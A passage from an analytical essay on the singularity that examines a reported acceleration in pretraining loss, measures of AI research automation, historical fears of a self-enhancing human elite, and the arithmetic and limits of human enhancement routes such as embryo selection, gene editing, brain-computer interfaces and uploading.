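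Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

The multiple is so large partly because the earlier period was so slow. The loss fell by 0.08 in about a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Then, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it barely changed for almost three years, while OpenAI's progress came mostly from later stages of training. The pace since February is fast even compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but nowhere near seven times faster.

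An anonymous forum user, gw (2026), also offers a fairly ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. The user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated human research to computers it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that arrived around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Pachocki similarly credits most of the fall to long-term research and investment in computing, and only part of it to automation. If gw is right, the curve is falling because OpenAI is working through a backlog of research, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone. If it keeps falling at the same rate through 2027, this explanation will look much weaker.

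Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects part of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into units.

Broader indexes of what models can do don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers about why. They suggest that models differ in how well they use a long output, which prediction loss doesn't measure. A model that predicts slightly worse could make up for it by reasoning at greater length, so a sudden improvement in prediction need not bring an equally sudden improvement in ability.

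The break does weaken one sceptical argument. In November 2025 El Louadi cited a smooth loss curve as evidence against self-improvement, but OpenAI's curve bent three months later. His own curve could hardly have bent anyway, because he calculated it from the growth of computing power used in training, which leaves out any gain from better methods.

### What would count as evidence of a loop

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* why better test scores aren't enough to show how much of AI research has been automated. Most benchmarks cover software engineering and leave out choosing research ideas, and a tool that does well in a test can be much less useful when people try to fit it into their work. They propose tracking 14 measures together, because each has weaknesses that others can make up for.

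Several of the measures would bear directly on the dispute. Companies could report how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, how they allocate computing power, and how much of their research budget goes to machines instead of salaries. If AI were replacing researchers, a company should make faster progress without hiring more of them. Randomized trials, in which some teams work with AI and others without it, would separate AI's contribution from the effect of extra money much better than staff polls can. Chan and colleagues admit that such trials take a lot of effort.

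Almost none of the published figures give Ord's generation time. The closest is METR's list of unreleased Anthropic models, which The Indian Express describes. Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. New models are therefore arriving one to three months apart, which is fast for something so expensive to build. But the feedback loop requires one model to help design the next, and training runs this close together may have overlapped. To measure the generation time, METR would need to know how much of each model's design came from the one before it.

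## The fear that an elite would enhance itself and stay in power

One fear about the singularity is that a small group of people will enhance themselves first and then use their new abilities to stay in power. Several writers have described similar elites since 1929, but they disagree about who would belong to them, whether the members would be enhanced at all, and whether anyone could ever remove them.

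### Bernal's scientists

In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, predicted that people would colonize space and replace parts of their bodies with machinery. He gave this, or something like it, about an even chance. He then asked whether all of humanity would change or only part of it. He thought evolution suggested that only part would, since more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it.

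Bernal knew that many aristocracies had looked permanent and then fallen. He thought they fell because aristocrats differed only superficially from other people, who could therefore imitate them, and because aristocrats were not progressing in a way that widened the gap. He thought scientists who altered their own bodies would differ from other people in a real way, and further research would keep increasing the difference. He guessed that the scientists and those who thought like them would make up about 10 percent of the world's population.

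Bernal expected scientists to gain power without seizing it, as governments came to depend more and more on expert advice, until the advisers were the real rulers. Everyone else would be well fed and content to leave the machinery to them, and psychology would give the rulers the means to maintain "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". By the time other people noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late. He thought rulers who weren't scientists would fail with the same methods, because they would grow inefficient and the clever people they had excluded would overthrow them. Even the scientists would turn into an ordinary aristocracy if they stopped increasing their power over nature.

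Bernal also gave reasons why the split might not happen. Science needs money and technicians from outside, and it needs talented recruits from the whole population, because nobody can tell which infants will become geniuses. Scientists also feel that they belong to humanity and would be shocked at the idea of abandoning it. Bernal thought these obstacles were decisive in 1929 but would weaken with time. If the split did come, the altered might reduce the numbers of the unaltered in self-defence, or leave them the Earth as "a human zoo" whose inhabitants wouldn't know they were being observed.

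The need for recruits may have been the most important of these obstacles, because it gives an elite a practical reason to educate other people's children. AI that can do research would weaken that reason far more than a test for infant genius would.

### Vinge's one sentence

Vinge, who wrote 64 years later, is the usual source for the fear in discussions of the singularity, but he gave it only a few lines. "IA for individual humans creates a rather sinister elite," he wrote, using IA to mean intelligence amplification. He argued that people have millions of years of "evolutionary baggage" that makes them treat competition as deadly. He thought much of this deadliness might be unnecessary today, when losers can adopt the winners' tricks and join the winners' enterprises. An amplified human would still have the old instincts, while a mind built from scratch might be much more benign.

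Vinge's claim describes what the elite would be like, but he didn't say how big it would be, whether it would govern or how long it would last. He also didn't explain why losers would stop being able to copy winners, which would have to happen for the elite to stay ahead. His contrast between people and machines looks weaker now, because the AI systems of 2026 learned from vast amounts of human writing and may have picked up some human baggage.

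He did not reject amplification either. The best outcome he could imagine was for humans to become their own successors, so that knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. Those who chose to stay unaltered would be treated kindly, and might even appear to be the masters of godlike slaves.

### The tiny elite in Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reproduced a much grimmer passage in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He had found it in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Its author supposes that machines can do everything better than people but remain under human control. A "tiny elite" would then control the large systems, as the author thinks one already did, but it would have better techniques for controlling the masses and would no longer need their work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, while a humane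 one might lower the birth rate until the rest died out. An elite of soft-hearted liberals might instead keep people healthy and busy with hobbies, and "treat" anyone who became dissatisfied.

Kurzweil revealed only on the next page of his book that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

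Kaczynski describes an elite that has better machines but has not enhanced its own brains. In his account only the masses are biologically engineered, because they need to be altered to bear a life without purpose. The passage is therefore poor evidence that anyone feared a *self-enhancing* elite, although it is a clear early statement of what might happen if a few people controlled all the machines.

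Joy wrote only briefly about enhancement, warning that if people used genetic engineering to turn themselves into "several separate and unequal species", they would threaten the equality on which democracy rests. His main fear was that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, which is nearly the opposite of rule by an elite.

### Silver's GenRich

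The Princeton geneticist Lee Silver described the enhanced class in the most detail, in his 1997 book *Remaking Eden*. An extract, *It's not the meek who will inherit* (Silver, 1998), describes an imagined United States in 2350. A tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry synthetic genes that their families have accumulated over three centuries. They control the economy, the media and the knowledge industry. The "Naturals" work as labourers and low-paid service providers.

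The classes separate slowly. For two centuries some Natural families find the money to have their children enhanced, but the genetic distance grows, and by 2350 hardly any Naturals move into the GenRich class. GenRich children go to well-equipped private schools, while underfunded state schools teach only basic skills. GenRich parents press their children not to marry Naturals. Then a survey of the few mixed couples finds that 90 percent are infertile, and biologists predict that there will be two separate species by the end of the millennium.

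Silver thought Aldous Huxley had been wrong to put a world government in charge of breeding in *Brave New World*. He expected parents who wanted healthy and successful children to drive enhancement instead, and he doubted that laws could stop them. A nuclear weapon costs billions of dollars and needs materials that governments control, whereas an enhancement clinic could be a small business in any country that allowed it.

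The prediction of two species is the weakest part. National Geographic's *Fear of a Eugenicist Planet* points out that a new species needs barriers that keep genes from flowing between it and the old one, and a population large enough to survive inbreeding and bad luck. Social pressure against mixed marriages would not completely stop that flow. Silver compares the process to dog breeding, but breeders took about a hundred generations to turn wolves into poodles and St Bernards, and all dogs still belong to one species. He expects most mixed couples to be infertile after about a dozen human generations, and the two species to be separate after fewer than forty. Genetic engineers might produce infertility faster than dog breeders, for example by changing the number of chromosomes, but parents would have little reason to buy that. Bernal's version is more plausible on this point, since people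 who had left for space would have few chances to marry anyone on Earth.

### Harari's superhumans

The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the fear to a much larger audience in *Homo Deus*. He expects enhancement to grow out of medicine, since a method that repairs memory in Alzheimer's patients would probably improve it in healthy people too. In MPR News' *Are cyborgs in our future?* (2017), he said such upgrades would at first be expensive and available only to a small elite, so economic inequality might become biological.

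Harari thinks an enhanced elite would be new. In an article reposted by the website Ecologise, he writes that the average duke was never more talented than the average peasant and owed his position to unjust laws and economic discrimination. By 2100, he writes, the rich might really be more talented, and the gap would then be "almost impossible to close". But a real gap isn't necessarily permanent. Glasses, for example, can close a real gap in eyesight. The gap in talent would last only if something kept the upgrade, or the next one, from everybody else.

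He has a stronger argument about why elites look after other people. In a part of the article reposted by Madan, he says that twentieth-century elites had a stake in solving the problems of the poor because they needed soldiers and workers. If elites no longer need them, a country such as India or Brazil might prefer to upgrade a few million rich people and forget the rest. A passage from the book, quoted in *On Homo Deus*, lists three developments that could make liberal beliefs obsolete. The first is that people lose their economic and military usefulness, and the third is the rise of "a new elite of upgraded" superhumans.

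The first development could make an elite safe without the third. If machines did all the work and all the fighting, whoever owned them could ignore everyone else and would not need a better memory. In *Is inequality about to get worse?*, Harari describes such an elite, which owns the most important algorithms and their data. He adds that authority might later pass from the elite to the algorithms.

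### Five claims that need separate evidence

Writers often slide from one version of the fear to another. *Beyond human limits*, a 2025 review of the ethics of enhancement, starts with the worry that only some people will be able to afford it and arrives, a paragraph later, at a genetic elite that dominates everyone else biologically. That is a long way to travel in a paragraph. There are at least five different claims involved:

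- **Unequal access:** some people can obtain an enhancement and others can't.
- **A competitive edge:** enhanced people do better than others in contests for jobs, money or office.
- **Entrenchment:** competition, politics and the passage of time can no longer undo the group's advantage.
- **Castes or species:** people inherit membership of groups with different standing or abilities, and few ever cross between them. The groups are separate species once they can no longer have fertile children together.
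- **Rule by one person:** a single individual holds power that nobody else can check or remove.

Two familiar institutions and Silver's scenario show how far apart these are:

| Case | Unequal access | Edge | Entrenchment | Castes or species | One ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private schooling | Yes | Often | No | No | No |
| Hereditary nobility | Yes, by law | Yes | For centuries, but not for good | Legal castes | Not necessarily |
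| Silver's GenRich | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Castes, then species | No |

Private schools can give their pupils an advantage for life, but the pupils' children are not born educated, and a government can tax the schools, close them or improve the alternatives. Nobility was much harder to remove because the law gave noble families land and offices and kept other people out. It produced castes without any biological difference, and reform or revolution eventually ended it in many countries.

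Something can also last a very long time without being entrenched. The economist Gregory Clark found that social status in England was as strongly correlated between generations at the end of a 400-year period as at the start, and suggested a genetic cause. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* rejects this explanation for ignoring what families pass on through culture. Whatever the cause, a steady correlation is compatible with a fading advantage. If each generation kept a hypothetical 80 percent of its parents' lead, only about a tenth would be left after ten generations.

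With genetic enhancement, the lead might fade much faster. Engineers can edit an embryo more easily than an adult, so each enhanced generation could fall behind the next one, whose parents bought a later version. *The final frontier* uses the philosopher Robert Sparrow's term for this, the "enhanced rat race". Someone enhanced in 2100 could lose out to a competitor in 2130 whose parents had no enhancements. In Silver's scenario, the enhanced families keep their lead because the genetic distance between families builds up until few can cross it. But if a clinic could insert all the synthetic genes into one embryo, a Natural family could catch up in a single generation. Silver's enhanced class stays closed only if the full set of genes remains too expensive or too difficult to provide.

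Silver's story doesn't require a singularity, because the classes could separate without GenRich scientists making discoveries faster and faster. *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025), a more sober study, doesn't require one either. It models the effect of changing many genes in an embryo at once, and finds that people with edited genomes could have a much lower risk of some common diseases. It also finds that inequality in risk, measured by the Gini index, would rise if only part of the population used the technique. The index is zero when everyone has the same risk and approaches one when a few people bear nearly all of it.

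By that measure, inequality can be worse when most people have a benefit and a minority lacks it than when only a tiny elite has it. Suppose, as an invented example, that everyone starts with the same risk of a disease and editing cuts it tenfold. The index is 0.09 when a tenth of the population has been edited, rises to about 0.52, close to its highest, when three-quarters have, and falls back to zero when everybody has.

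In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, the philosopher Greg Bognar (2025) describes how enhancement could divide society even if everyone had access to it. He imagines a liberal democracy in which enhancements are safe, affordable and voluntary, but many people distrust the government, scientists and large companies. They refuse enhancement for themselves and their children, as many people refused the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. The descendants of those who accept it become healthier, more intelligent and richer, and two classes form. Kurzweil's usual reply to worries about inequality, that new technology soon becomes cheap, would not solve this problem, because the enhancements are already affordable.

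Bognar is less convinced by the extreme versions, in which rulers breed people as servants or soldiers, because building machines would be cheaper, quicker and less risky for an evil mastermind. He also considers the usual argument somewhat circular. Anyone who assumes that only a narrow elite gets the technology still has to explain why governments didn't ban it or help others to obtain it.

Rule by one person is a separate issue, because a dictator doesn't need enhancement and an enhanced class doesn't need a leader. Bernal's, Silver's and Harari's elites each contain millions of people, who would have rivals inside their own class. The closest these texts come to an enhanced dictator is a line Joy quotes from Moravec, about how dangerous one human could be "once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot". Bostrom describes a similar scenario, in which a single upload improves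 itself until nobody can stop it. Improvement would probably have to be very fast for one person to outstrip everyone else, including other enhanced people, so this version of the fear relies most on a singularity. Silver's version would take three centuries, during which voters could object.

### Fukuyama on equal rights

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, argued that enhancement could do political damage even before any elite took control, and that it might damage equality first. Americans declared in 1776 that all men are created equal, but excluded women and Black people, and it took long and painful struggles to establish that being human entitles someone to equal rights. According to Fukuyama, this principle depends on the belief that everyone shares a human essence, and that differences in skin colour, beauty and even intelligence are trivial by comparison.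 Because enhancement would modify that essence, he asked what rights the enhanced would claim, and how their rights would compare with those of the people left behind.

He also worried that if some people enhanced themselves, others might feel pressured to do the same, and that citizens of the poorest countries probably wouldn't be able to.

An article in the magazine Reason replied that political equality was never based on biological facts, since liberal law already applies equally to people with very unequal abilities. It also questioned the idea of a fixed human essence, arguing that the next generation would be no less human if engineers learned to suppress a gene for suicidal depression. This is a good answer to the claim that enhanced people would be entitled to more, but it is less reassuring about what they would demand.

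### Buchanan and Agar on higher moral status

Philosophers have mostly argued about the entitlement, asking whether an enhanced human could have a higher *moral status* than a person. A being's moral status is how much it counts morally, in its own right, compared with other beings. Most people think a person has a higher status than a sheep.

In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan argued against the idea that enhancement would create beings with a higher moral status than persons. On the view he discusses, a person is a being that can act on reasons, hold others accountable and be held accountable in turn. This ability is a threshold, so everyone who has it at all has the same status, even though some people reason much better than others. Raising the ability further would therefore produce, in his words, "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". Buchanan also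 pointed out that persons are already inviolable, so it is hard to see what more anyone could owe to a superior being. He added that nobody has described what would qualify a being for the higher status, though he allowed that this might be only a failure of imagination.

In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2012), Nicholas Agar tried to answer all three points. He compares moral status to a language school with introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal in how much Spanish they know. Learning a little more doesn't move a student up a class, but learning a lot does. Likewise, all existing people might be in one class of moral status, with another above it that nobody has reached.

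Agar follows the philosopher Jeff McMahan in arguing that inviolability seems to have degrees. Many people would accept the sacrifice of a few nuclear-plant workers if that were the only way to stop the reactor from destroying a town. A "post-person" might therefore be more inviolable than we are. If this higher status consists in some form of reasoning, we should expect to be unable to describe it, because anyone who really understood that reasoning could already do it and would be a post-person too.

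None of this shows that a higher moral status exists, so Agar argues for it by induction. We already recognize three levels: no status for rocks, some for animals that can feel, and more for persons. Reasoning has no obvious upper limit, so he thinks it would be surprising if the levels stopped with us. He also argues that we should defer on questions of moral status to sincere beings who reason much better than we do, and he expects them to recognize a fourth level.

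Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons, even if they always treated us exactly as morality required. Humans perform painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to treat human diseases, and nobody would put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for those treatments. If post-persons stood in the same relation to us, they could be justified in sacrificing us in emergencies and also for great benefits to themselves, which he calls "supreme opportunities". They would owe us little in return. Agar argues that we have no duty to create such needy beings, so we should avoid the risk, even though he is not certain that post-persons are possible.

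His argument is weakest in its comparison with monkeys. He considers the alternative view that it is wrong to sacrifice persons because they can reason about what to do, an ability we would still have after post-persons arrived. He rejects this view because he thinks beings of higher status may generally use those of lower status. His examples are that rabbits may eat carrots and doctors may experiment on monkeys. But carrots and monkeys are not persons in Buchanan's sense, so these examples fit the alternative view just as well. His appeal to superior judges is also weak, because the judges would be ruling on their own privileges. Their sincerity would not make them reliable, since the aristocrats who imagined that they were more talented than their peasants may well have been sincere too.

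Jesse Gray (2020) bases moral status on vulnerability. *Weak transhumanism* notes that, on this view, radical enhancement could even lower a being's status, because a being that is harder to hurt needs less protection.

If Buchanan is right, an enhanced elite would have no moral claim to rule, but equal moral status might not protect everyone else's political rights. Women and Black Americans were well above any threshold for personhood in 1776, and that didn't give them the vote.

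## Whether people could enhance themselves in a runaway way

Bernal's scientists stay ahead of everyone else by continually altering themselves, and Silver's GenRich do so by adding new genes in every generation. But a steady supply of improvements becomes a runaway only if each improvement speeds up the next. A drug that gave everybody ten extra IQ points, for example, would start a loop only if the cleverer chemists then found a better drug faster.

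The main routes differ enormously in how long one round takes, which Ord calls the generation time. The gains below are in IQ points where possible. IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

| Route | Gain per step | Time per step | Does the gain speed the next step? | Can living adults use it? | State in 2025 and 2026 |
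|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and brain stimulation | Two or three points at best, for a few hours | About a decade for a new drug | Barely | Yes | On sale |
| Embryo selection | 3 to 7 points on paper | 25 to 30 years | Slightly | Only for their children | On sale, unproven |
| Embryo editing | Half a point or less per edit | 25 to 30 years | Slightly | Only for their children | Research |
| Repeated selection in lab-grown cells | Possibly dozens of points | Months per round, then a childhood | Not between rounds | No | Not yet possible in humans |
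| Brain-computer interfaces | None so far for healthy people | Several years | Not so far | Yes | Trials with disabled patients |
| Uploading | Unknown, possibly very large | Possibly very short | Yes | Perhaps | Maps of insect brains and a speck of mouse brain |

### Drugs and stimulation

In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of trials of stimulants in healthy adults. Modafinil improved performance on mental tests by 0.12 standard deviations on average, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21. Dextroamphetamine made no clear difference. On the IQ scale these gains would equal two or three points, although the tests mostly measured narrower skills such as memory and attention.

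The drugs may worsen performance on harder problems. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues asked 40 volunteers to fill a virtual backpack with the most valuable set of items it could carry. On stimulants, the volunteers tried harder and took longer but made worse choices. A 2015 review by Jared Horvath and colleagues found that a single session of passing a weak electric current through the scalp had no reliable effect on healthy people's thinking, though other researchers disputed their method.

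If a drug made pharmacologists 2 percent more productive, which is a generous assumption, a successor that would have taken them ten years to develop would arrive about ten weeks early. The second drug's gain also may not add to the first's, since a brain that already has enough of a chemical signal doesn't benefit from more.

### The arithmetic of embryo selection

A couple who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) usually have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can take a few cells from each one, read the DNA and calculate a *polygenic score*, which adds up thousands of genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in large studies. The parents then implant the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is roughly

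gain = i(n) × σ × r / √2

Here i(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The trait's standard deviation is σ, and r is the correlation between the score and the trait, which is the square root of the share of variance that the score explains. The formula divides by √2 because the embryos are siblings, whose genetic scores have only half the variance found in the general population.

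With ten embryos and a score that explains 5 percent of the variance in IQ, r is about 0.224, and the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.224 / 1.41, or about 3.7 points. Other combinations give:

| Variance explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 | 15.0 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |
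| 80% | 11.0 | 14.6 | 23.8 | 30.8 |

Embryo selection has diminishing returns in both the accuracy of the genetic score and the number of embryos. To double the gain, the score would have to explain four times as much variance, or a couple with ten embryos would need about a thousand.

Most of the disagreement among published estimates comes from which row of the table they use. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated a gain of 11.5 points from selecting the best of ten embryos. As *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains, they assumed that the selectable differences between siblings had a standard deviation of 7.5 points. This is equivalent to using a score that explains half of all variance in IQ, and nobody had a score close to that.

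In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested the scores available at the time. They paired up real people whose DNA they had, simulated the embryos each pair might produce, and scored them. Their score explained 4.3 percent of the variance in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 points, and choosing the best of five, a typical number for one IVF cycle, gained about 2.5. They estimated that choosing from a thousand embryos would gain only 1.7 times as much as choosing from ten. That figure appears to come from their simplified formula, and the exact values of i(n) give 2.1, but either way, having 100 times as many embryos only roughly doubles the gain.

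The newest claim is more than twice as high. In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics released a set of models called Vitruvian and advertised "14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Few couples would choose the worst embryo, so the fair comparison is with an average one. Nucleus's own white paper estimates the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. These figures follow from the formula if the score explains 19 percent of the variance between siblings, as the company reports.

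The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that any score of this kind could explain at most 14 percent of the variation within families, which would limit the gain from ten embryos to about 6 points. Nucleus's 19 percent may be compatible with that limit. Nucleus tested its score on siblings who had taken a short reasoning test, and short tests are noisy, so the company adjusted the result upwards to estimate the link with underlying ability. The 14 percent has no such adjustment. If the test's reliability is about 0.6, the unadjusted Nucleus figure is between 11 and 12 percent, which is under the limit. The adjustment is standard, and parents presumably care more about ability than about scores on a short test. But it means the 7 points are partly an inference about ability, which nobody measured directly.

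### Why real gains would be smaller

The formula assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child, but many don't. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* models the losses at each stage, from abnormal embryos through failed implantation to miscarriage, using data from two groups of IVF patients. Without those losses, selecting from ten embryos with the best score of 2016 would gain about 3 points. With them, the expected gain was 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. If a 7-point gain shrank in the same proportion, between 1 and 1.6 points would remain. Young couples without fertility problems would lose less, but the number of embryos falls with the mother's age, and some patients end up with only one.

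A score can also predict differences across a population without predicting differences between siblings. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* notes that some early studies confused the direct effects of genes with the advantages of the families in which those genes were common. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same family, so only the direct effects help in choosing between them. Nucleus tested its score on siblings, but they were of European ancestry, and such scores work considerably worse for other groups.

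Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by members of Karavani's team, adds that parents will probably want to select for several traits at once, which reduces the gain in each. They may also get traits they didn't ask for, since a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is correlated with the risk of autism and anorexia.

Even if the estimated average gain is correct, the result for any one child is hard to predict. Karavani and colleagues consider a favourable case in which selection adds 6 IQ points and the genetic score and the parents' IQs together capture all the genetic influence on the trait. The selected child of average parents would have an expected IQ of 106, but the 95 percent range would run from about 88 to 125, with a one-in-four chance of a below-average IQ. The team also studied 28 large families with an average of almost ten grown children each. The child with the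 highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families, compared with about a tenth if the child had been picked at random.

No one has tested any of this in adults who were selected as embryos, because there are none yet. The oldest children born after polygenic screening are about six, and City News Service's *Super babies?* cites an estimate that there were hundreds of these children worldwide in 2025. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised doctors not to offer polygenic screening, even for disease, and said that selecting for intelligence falls outside reproductive medicine. In September 2026 an advertising watchdog recommended that the company Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify a couple's smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. In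 *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) expects use of polygenic selection to grow anyway, because parents want the traits on offer.

### Editing genes one at a time

Editing could in principle add variants that neither parent carries, whereas selection can only choose among the embryos the parents produce. Editing also doesn't depend on the number of embryos, but each variant has little effect. According to Gwern's *Embryo editing*, the largest effect of a single change found in one big study of intelligence is about half an IQ point. That compares well with selection after IVF losses, and edits can be added together, but most variants do less. Even if every edit had the largest effect, matching Nucleus's 7 points would take at least 14 edits.

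Scientists would also need to know which variants to change. A polygenic score can work well with markers that only sit near the genes that matter, because the two are usually inherited together, but editing those markers would do nothing. Each cut also risks damaging DNA elsewhere, and current methods can't safely make more than a few edits in an embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos. He had tried to make the children resistant to HIV, and he went to prison for the experiment. In 2025 at least two American startups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they would develop embryo editing to prevent disease.

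### One round every 25 years

Suppose none of these problems existed, and every couple in some group chose the best of ten embryos with a 19 percent score, generation after generation. The group would gain 7 points every 25 to 30 years, so its average IQ would be about 128 after four generations, or a little over a century. That would be an extraordinary society, but about one person in thirty today is already as clever as its typical member would be. The group would also keep the full gain only if its members had children with each other, because a child with one selected and one unselected parent would inherit, on average, only half of the advantage.

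This growth is linear. For it to become a runaway, the more intelligent descendants would have to increase the gain per generation or shorten the generations. They could increase the gain somewhat. With a thousand embryos and a score that captured everything genetic about IQ (80 percent of the variance, at the high end of the usual estimates), each generation would gain about 31 points instead of the present 7. That is the limit of choosing among one couple's embryos, and greater intelligence would not raise it.

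The steps in human self-enhancement can hardly get shorter. A person selected as an embryo in 2026 might contribute to genetics in the 2050s and do their best work later. In 2026, Anthropic was finishing new models one to three months apart. Even at one model every three months, a company would finish a hundred models before the child turned 25.

### Selection without growing up

Shulman and Bostrom's larger claim was that another technology could get round this delay. They thought ordinary embryo selection would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but that this second technology could change that. If biologists could turn stem cells into sperm and eggs, they could select the best embryos, make sperm and eggs from those embryos' stem cells, and cross these to produce a new set of embryos. They could then repeat the process without anyone being born in between. Shulman and Bostrom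 suggested that the cells would take six months or less to mature in each round.

If each round of *iterated embryo selection* added 7 points, ten rounds would add 70 points in five years. The same gain would take ten ordinary generations, or 250 to 300 years. Gwern thinks the first birth from this process could be one of the most important events in history.

The real total would probably be lower. Every round uses up some of the genetic differences the next one depends on. Crossing close relatives brings harmful recessive genes together, so the process needs many donors at the start or has to use part of its selection to avoid the damage. With many donors, the child would be only distantly related to most of them, and few parents may want that. The scores are also derived from ordinary people. Nobody has ever had the genome that ten rounds would produce, and the only way to find out whether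 the score still works for such a genome is to raise the child.

Farm animals suggest how much room for enhancement there might be. Researchers raised chickens of a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed, and the modern birds grew more than four times as heavy by the same age. Selection can evidently take a trait far outside its old range. The modern birds also have more trouble with their hearts and legs, which suggests that pushing one trait so hard is risky.

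Iterated selection would be fast, but it would not be recursive in Good's sense, because the embryos in each round contribute only their DNA to the next. The first person who could use the extra intelligence to improve the method would be ready after five years of laboratory work and another 25 of growing up. The result would be one enormous increase in intelligence about every 30 years, which might matter more to politics than the absence of a runaway.

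None of this is possible yet. The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast that the first live birth from stem-cell-derived sperm or eggs would happen by 2033. Conception, a startup backed by Sam Altman, is trying to make human eggs from blood cells. In early 2026, City News Service still described such work as at the frontier of biotechnology.

### Brain-computer interfaces

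An implant could avoid the long wait, since an adult who received one could start work on the next model that week. In 1993 Vinge thought that a link carrying only 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients, and that a connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second. Progress has been slow by comparison. In 2023 a Stanford team reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly produced 62 words a minute through an implant, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. In 2024 the first patient with an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second. These devices are wonderful for such patients, but a healthy person can already do better with a mouse and a voice.

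A faster connection between brain and computer might not help much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human senses take in about a billion bits per second, while people type, talk and play video games at about ten bits per second. If the brain makes decisions at roughly that rate, its speed would still limit a user with a perfect connection to a supercomputer.

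The more interesting device would add to thinking itself, for example by supplying extra working memory. Vinge considered this far harder than reading signals from the brain, and doubted that placing a grid of receivers in a developed brain would work. He thought the connection might have to be present while the brain formed, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos. If he was right, the most powerful implants would be for children, and the 25-year wait would return.

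If he was wrong, interfaces could form a loop, but it would be slow compared with software. Neuralink was founded in 2016 and first operated on a person in 2024. Better engineers might shorten the design work, but people would still have to test each device, implant it and watch for infections, and sensible users would not want a new operation every few months.

### Uploading

An uploaded person would escape most of these delays by being software. They, or whoever owned the upload, could run it on faster computers, make a thousand copies, change something in one copy and restore the original if the change went badly. An uploaded neuroscientist running at ten times human speed could do a decade of research on better uploading in a year, and the improved version could start the next round immediately. Uploads therefore meet the conditions for recursion in the same way as AI, and they face the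 same bottlenecks, including chip factories.

Being faster and more numerous would not make uploads more intelligent, however, and Chalmers's point that emulation is not extendible still holds. To become cleverer, uploads would have to redesign themselves, which would require understanding how a brain produces thought. Paul Allen's complexity brake applies fully to anyone trying to improve a copied human brain without wrecking the person, though it is a weak argument against AI.

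The technology is also the furthest away. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, about 140,000 neurons. The next year another group published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and fills more than a million cubic millimetres. A wiring diagram would still have to be turned into a working mind. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986, and almost four decades later they still had no complete emulation of it.

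### Vinge's easier road

Vinge expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building AI, since evolution had already done the hard part. In a 2005 talk, he also said amplification was preferable because amplified researchers might be able to keep up with events as the singularity approached, and so keep some control over them. He accepted his friend Mike Gannis's objection that amplified people would keep their evolved aggression, but hoped that doing the research in public and letting as many people as possible benefit would reduce the danger.

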